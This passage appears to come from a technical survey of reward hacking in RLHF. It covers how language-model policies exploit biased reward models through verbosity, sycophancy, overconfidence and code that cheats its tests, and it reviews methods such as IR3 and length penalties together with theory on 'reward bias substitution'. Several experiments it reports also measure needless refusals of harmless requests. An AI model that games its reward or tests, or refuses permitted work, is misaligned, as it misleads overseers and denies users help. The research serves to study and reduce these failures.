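The warnings could also do harm. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside average rewards of about 2,000. This made it warn of reward hacking every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On KeyCorridor, switching off the hacking rule raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, though this comparison used only three runs per setting.

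These reward functions don't have to be potential-based, so no theorem guarantees that they leave the best policy unchanged. The only safeguard is the comparison with the agent's success rate, which requires a measure of success that the reward can't influence. Open-ended requests to a chat model usually lack one. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with sparse rewards and a well-structured interface, and explicitly exclude RLHF. They studied bonuses that an agent can exploit, but not the spurious correlations that a judge learns from preference data.

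### Inferring the reward that a policy follows

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers the reward that would explain how reinforcement learning changed a policy. By the formula behind DPO, a response that became more likely during training must have a higher reward than one that became less likely. If training made one response three times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by β ln 6, or about 1.8β.

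Beigi and colleagues estimate this reward without computing the probabilities. They give a network five responses to the same prompt, one from the trained policy and four from the model before training, and train it to score the trained policy's response highest. A sparse autoencoder then splits the network's score into contributions from separate features.

To find the features responsible for hacking, the researchers need about 100 to 500 responses that they know exploited the reward. A feature counts as hacking if it raises the score on these responses and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. The score then has a hacking part, which comes from these features, and a clean part, which comes from the rest. Beigi and colleagues use the two parts in four ways:

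- Clean training rewards only the clean part.
- Penalized training subtracts η times the hacking part from the clean part.
- Capped training rewards the clean part while keeping the average hacking part below a limit.
- Distillation samples 16 responses per prompt, selects the one with the best penalized score and trains the policy to imitate it.

If a response has a clean part of 2 and a hacking part of 1, its original score is 3. Clean training gives it 2, which removes the incentive to use the hacking features. Penalized training with η = 1 gives it 1, so using those features lowers the reward. Penalized training resembles Fein and colleagues' correction with α above 1 and carries the same risk of penalizing useful detail.

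### How well the inferred reward works

To test the reconstruction, Beigi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B policies with five known reward models and compared the inferred rewards with the originals. The rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. They also trained new policies on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 rated the new policies' answers above those of the original policies 46% to 49% of the time, so the two sets of policies behaved similarly.

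The hacking part of the score identified exploitative responses well. For length bias, it had a 0.88 chance of ranking a hacked response above an ordinary one, compared with 0.79 for a simple length-based rule. Its 22 features covered verbose elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists, so the method gives more detail than a word count.

The table shows how policies changed after correction. "Gold reward" is the score from a reward model used as a proxy for true quality. The next column gives the share of responses that were both longer and worse than alternatives, and the last column gives the share of harmless requests the policy refused.

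| Training | Gold reward | Longer and worse | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 3.52 | 42% | 23.4% |
| PPO with a length penalty | 3.85 | 32% | 16.8% |
| clean | 4.21 | 21% | 10.8% |
| penalized | 4.38 | 16% | 8.2% |
| capped | 4.35 | 15% | 8.8% |
| distillation | 4.12 | 24% | 11.5% |

All four versions beat the length penalty on these measures. The policies still refused about 90% of harmful requests, so the drop in needless refusals did not come from refusing less overall. Distillation was somewhat weaker here but took only 5 to 10 GPU-hours, compared with 20 to 50 for the others.

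The inferred reward can still treat a side effect of training as a goal, much as a judge learns to reward length. If training for correctness also made the policy's answers longer, a network that can't check correctness will reward longer answers. The high correlations suggest this was not a large problem for the five reward models tested, but a harder task could make it worse.

Of the methods in this section, IR3 comes closest to removing spurious correlations from a learned reward. Beigi and colleagues measured two of these correlations directly. The reconstruction works across several reward models, but the diagnosis is less general, because someone has to notice a bias and collect examples of it before the method can find the features involved. For example, IR3 could have broken a preference for goblins down into features only after someone had collected responses that mentioned goblins.

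### Catching biases that nobody labeled

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) generate the examples automatically. They train one policy to exploit a frozen reward model, and they train a classifier to detect the exploits from the reward model's activations. When they later train the real policy, they multiply each reward by a power of the classifier's estimated probability that the response is genuine. This requires positive rewards, since multiplying a negative reward by a number between 0 and 1 would raise it.

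A classifier trained on one kind of exploit also reduced others, but by varying amounts. PPO without a classifier produced answers averaging 347 tokens. A classifier trained only on agreement with users' mistakes cut this to 178, close to the 162 reached with a classifier trained on length. It was much less effective against code that cheats on its tests, lowering the cheating rate from 61% to 48%, whereas a classifier trained on such code lowered it to 20%.

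## Checking that a bias was removed and not moved

A correction can remove a judge's preference for long answers and still leave the policy other ways to raise its score without writing better answers. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where removing one spurious feature from the reward leads the policy to exploit another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that training an image classifier to ignore one shortcut made it rely more on a second. To detect substitution in a language model, a developer has to examine what the policy writes after training with the corrected judge.

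### Why a correction passes its own test

Let R̃ be the judge's score, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be features of a response, such as length, stated confidence and agreement with the user. On an audit set, a fixed collection of responses, the developer uses linear regression to fit

R̃ ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + …

If φ₁ is length, the corrected score is

M(R̃) = R̃ − g₁φ₁.

Repeating the regression on the corrected scores gives a length coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. This is true for any judge, so the correction can't fail this test. New responses of the same kind would give nearly the same result.

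But the policy trains on its own responses, where features may be related differently. Its shorter answers may also be more confident or less complete. When training stops favoring length, these other properties can change too, even though the correction did not change their coefficients.

It is hard to predict how penalizing one bias will change others. In the Reddit data described earlier, responses that sided with the poster were shorter than the others, so a length penalty could increase agreement. But Lamparth and colleagues also cite Beigi and colleagues' work on adversarial auditing, in which a policy trained to exploit either length or agreement increased both. In that case, a length penalty might reduce agreement.

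The choice of audit set can reverse the direction of a correction. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues used a judge whose score depends on length through φ₁ + φ₁², where φ₁ is the response's length in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. On an audit set with the same average length as the reference policy, the fitted coefficient was 1.0, so the correction penalized length. On a set whose responses were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the coefficient was −1.4, so the correction rewarded length. With the same judge and reference policy, the first correction lowered the true reward by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.14.

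### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To look for substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general requests from UltraFeedback. The judge was Skywork-Llama-8B, and the reward was

r′ = r − λ × (number of tokens)/100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds, for 600 steps, with β = 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per response.

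They then measured response length on new requests and accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions. On 1,000 open-ended TriviaQA questions, the model gave an answer and the probability that the answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers against the key. Finally, they measured how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user questioned it.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
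|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers given up when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At λ = 8, TriviaQA accuracy was 15 percentage points lower than without the penalty, and the model was more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither figure much, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed them and called the penalty a success. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to be sure of. Agreement with the user showed no clear trend at either strength.

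Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. At λ = 8, a ten-token phrase expressing doubt lowers the reward by 0.8 points, and Fein and colleagues had already found that this judge gives higher scores to answers without such phrases. The policy therefore gains twice by leaving them out. The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested whether the judge gave confident answers higher scores in these runs.

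Dropped hedges also don't explain most of the result. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and 0.15 of that 0.19 increase came from lower accuracy on trivia, which dropping hedges shouldn't cause.

The penalty may have been too strong. Training without it added only 12 tokens to the average response, while training with λ = 8 made responses 22 tokens shorter on average than before training. The results also varied widely between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8. The experiment used one policy, one judge and one dataset, and no other group appears to have repeated it.

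In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three models using PPO with a length penalty. Win rates still fell late in training, and the policies had started to refuse requests out of excessive caution. The researchers gave examples of these refusals, but they did not compare refusal rates with those of policies trained without the penalty.

Other length corrections have worked well. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO doubled Qwen3-8B's average response length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales rewards within each group kept the average length at 1,178 tokens and raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8. The gain is large, but a single benchmark can miss a loss elsewhere, as MMLU missed one in the penalty experiment.

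### Five possible outcomes

Let π be the policy trained with the original judge and π′ the policy trained with the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by two kinds of change:

Δⱼ = average of φⱼ under π′ − average of φⱼ under π,

ΔJ = average true reward under π′ − average true reward under π.

They compute Δⱼ for every spurious feature on the developer's list except the one that the correction targets.

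| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| rises | success | success with side effects |
| stays the same | no effect | substitution (neutral) |
| falls | overcorrection | substitution (harmful) |

Measured changes are never exactly zero, so a change counts only if it exceeds a margin of error, such as 1.96 standard errors. With a long list of features, some will exceed this margin by chance. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms to avoid missing a case of substitution.

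They classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, taking TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as the other spurious feature. With MMLU accuracy as the true reward, the same result would be neutral substitution. They did not measure whether answers to general requests improved, although the judge was meant to reward such improvements.

The classification also does not account for the direction of a change. A length correction that makes answers both better and less flattering counts as a success with side effects, although most developers would welcome both changes. A report should therefore give each Δⱼ with its sign.

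### What no audit set can show

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on an audit set can reliably distinguish these outcomes. Let μ be the distribution of audit responses, R the true reward and Φ the list of features. The theorem covers every test score B that depends only on the joint distribution of

(R̃, M(R̃), R, Φ) under μ.

Such measures B include ranking accuracy, correlations with length, and distances between rewards such as EPIC. For any β > 0, there are a judge, a correction, an audit set and four reference policies for which every such B has the same value under all four policies. Yet the correction succeeds with the first policy, succeeds with side effects with the second, causes substitution with the third and overcorrects with the fourth. Even knowing the true quality of every audit response doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because R is already among the inputs to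 B.

The proof uses three features, which we can call length (φ₁), confidence (φ₂) and quality (φ₃). The true reward is φ₃, the judge's score is φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, and the corrected score is φ₂ + φ₃. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set. In the reference policy's responses, they follow a normal distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ. Under a KL penalty, a reward with weights c on the features moves their averages to Σc/β. The correction changes c from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 1), so

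Δ₂ = −Σ₁₂/β and ΔJ = −Σ₁₃/β.

Here Σ₁₂ is the correlation of length with confidence, and Σ₁₃ is its correlation with quality. With β = 1, four reference policies give four outcomes:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | success with side effects |
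| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | substitution (harmful) |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | overcorrection |

In the third row, the reference policy's longer answers tend to be better and less confident. When the reward stops favoring length, quality falls and confidence rises. The audit set is identical in every row, and the correlations that determine the outcome appear only in the reference policy's responses. (The published proof uses a length–confidence correlation of +0.5 where this table has −0.5. Confidence then falls, which still counts as a change.)

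A second theorem shows that a developer who knows ΔJ and every Δⱼ from the responses of both trained policies can always identify the outcome. The proof is short because these same numbers define the outcomes.

The first theorem shows that a good audit score can't guarantee success, but it doesn't establish how often such scores mislead. In practice, they are somewhat informative. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with policy performance under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO. An audit can therefore rule out poor reward models before policy training.

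The audit is more useful if its responses come from the reference policy. The developer can then weight each response to a prompt by e^(reward/β) and estimate the average of any feature f under the best policy:

Σᵢ f(yᵢ)e^(R(yᵢ)/β) / Σᵢ e^(R(yᵢ)/β).

Doing this once with the original scores and once with the corrected ones gives estimates of Δⱼ and ΔJ without any training. The estimates become unreliable when the best policy gives high probability to responses that the reference policy rarely produces. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 point above the others gets about 22,000 times as much weight as each of them, so the estimate for that prompt depends almost entirely on that response.

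### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two length corrections: Huang and colleagues' method, which fits a curve, and Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction. They used each of five reward models to select the best of 64 responses to each prompt. The fitted curve nearly removed the pooled correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval, reducing its average size from 0.316 to 0.037, but it did not do the same for the within-prompt correlations, which the table gives for each model. The length-adjusted win rates compare the responses selected after each correction with those selected before it.

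| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | With fitted curve | With direction removed | Win rate, fitted curve | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
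| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

With the fitted curve, all four newer models preferred shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original one. On grade-school math, the same method left all five models preferring longer answers. The four newer ones had almost no length preference before, with correlations between −0.02 and +0.03, but afterward their correlations were between +0.07 and +0.15. Accuracy with the AllenAI model as the judge fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

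The AllenAI model's loss after direction removal had already shown that a smaller within-prompt correlation doesn't guarantee better answers. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the largest reversal under the fitted curve but still won slightly more than half of its comparisons, so a larger correlation doesn't always mean worse answers.

The fitted curve's win rates are all within 2 points of 50%, so its gains and losses are both small. Length-adjusted win rates also still depend somewhat on length. In a test cited by Lamparth and colleagues, one model's rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. In their own re-test, they did not track confidence or agreement, so the losses could be overcorrection or substitution. They also used the fitted curve at its default strength, without tuning it for each reward model. Fein and Lamparth helped develop the direction-removal method.

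### The evidence for thirty methods

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning and found none that gave enough evidence of a clean success. In five of them, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test. Another twelve improved the policy but did not report what happened to a full list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true reward.

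ODIN, RRM and Crome are among the twelve. Crome's evaluation went further than most because Srivastava and colleagues also measured refusals of harmless requests, which were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common than with an ordinary reward model. None of the 30 works measured whether the policy became more confident. The survey's authors proposed the standard it applies after most of these works had appeared, so many of the methods may have removed a bias without moving it, but nobody has fully tested them.

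One of the thirteen, *Patterning in Practice* (2026), shows how a correction can create a new problem. Wang, Donoway and Murfet changed the weights of training pairs to reduce a reward model's reliance on style, and its accuracy on one set of easy safety questions fell by 44 points. They traced the drop to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. These pairs now had less weight, and the reward model had moved towards preferring short refusals of harmless requests. They didn't train a policy with it, so the effect on policy training is unknown.

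Fixed test sets remain common in newer work. *HARVE* (2026) edits the weights that turn a reward model's internal numbers into a score, after finding that reward hacking involves several directions in those numbers. Across eight reward models, the edit added 21 points to the rate at which they scored a good response above a hacked one in the targeted categories. The test used fixed pairs, so the impossibility theorem applies to it.

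*BiasReducer* provides stronger evidence because it also tests the responses policies produce. It used its corrected reward model to select responses with best-of-N and to train two policies from different families, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The responses became less verbose and less sycophantic, with no loss of quality.

### A procedure for checking a correction

The recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues lead to a procedure that a developer can follow for any correction:

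1. List the features to track before training. The list should include at least length, stated confidence and agreement with the user, as well as anything that matched-pair tests have shown the judge to reward.
2. Measure the standard deviation of the judge's scores on a fixed set of responses, before and after the correction. If it changed, rescale the corrected scores to match the original.
3. Take at least two reference policies from different model families. Train each with the original judge and with the corrected one, using several seeds. Best-of-N sampling is a cheaper first test.
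4. Measure every listed feature in the new policies' responses. Check correctness with an answer key, with people, or with a judge built independently of the reward.
5. If correctness falls, repeat the test with smaller amounts of the correction. If none of them beats the original judge, the correction needs a different target.

The second step matters because a correction can spread the scores out. Suppose length, confidence and quality each have a standard deviation of 1, and a judge weights them 0.5, 1 and 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.6) and worse (−0.4), so the length bonus partly cancels the other two terms. Removing it raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41. With β fixed, this loosens the KL penalty as much as dividing β by 1.26. Without rescaling, the developer couldn't tell whether a feature changed because the judge's preferences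 changed or because the policy moved further from the reference.

This invented table shows the results for a length correction, after rescaling:

| Measure | Policy A, original judge | Policy A, corrected judge | Policy B, original judge | Policy B, corrected judge | Margin of error for a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (words) | 310 | 240 | 280 | 235 | 12 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
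| Accepts a user's wrong answer | 31% | 30% | 28% | 29% | 3 points |
| Correct answers | 61% | 65% | 58% | 53% | 2 points |

The correction worked for policy A, at least on the features in the table. For policy B it is harmful substitution, because confidence rose by 0.07 and correctness fell by 5 points. Averaging the two policies would hide both results, since correctness would appear to fall only from 59.5% to 59%. The developer next trains policy B with half the correction. If 61% of its answers are then correct and its confidence is 0.75, the full correction was too strong for this policy, and the developer can use the weaker one.

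The check doesn't need much computing power. Lamparth and colleagues ran each of their training experiments on a single rented GPU by training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. But a short run can miss exploits that appear only later, so a developer should repeat the measurements during the full training run.

### What the check can miss

A policy can exploit a feature that isn't on the list. If the developer above had tracked only length and agreement, policy B's result would have looked like overcorrection, with no sign that confidence was involved. A developer can conclude from this check only that no substitution occurred among the features measured.

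Averages can also hide a change. If a policy becomes more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right, its average confidence may stay the same while its confidence becomes less informative. Comparing confidence on right and wrong answers, as in the GRPO experiment, would reveal this, but each feature would need its own test.

It is also hard to decide which features are spurious. Extra length often makes an answer more complete, and Lamparth and colleagues don't count a feature as spurious if it affects true reward in this way. A policy that switches to exploiting a partly useful feature would therefore not count as substitution under their definition.

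The largest gap is that the true reward is often unknown. Advice and creative writing don't have answer keys the way trivia questions do, and experts may disagree about them. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, had three psychiatrists rate the same mental health responses using the same criteria. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Through interviews, the researchers traced the differences to incompatible clinical approaches, so averaging more ratings would not reveal a single correct score.

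Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use penalties written during training instead of relying on a fixed list. At intervals, a language model reads the policy's latest responses and writes penalties for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to favor. A judge applies these penalties to every response. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue longer and the final results were better.

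Without the penalties, the habits spread to most responses and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score. The method still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, which suggests that the retrained model had other flaws to exploit. Each new penalty can also cause substitution, and the language model that writes the penalties may miss habits that it is biased toward itself. Only an external benchmark that measures what the habit damages can reveal such a failure.
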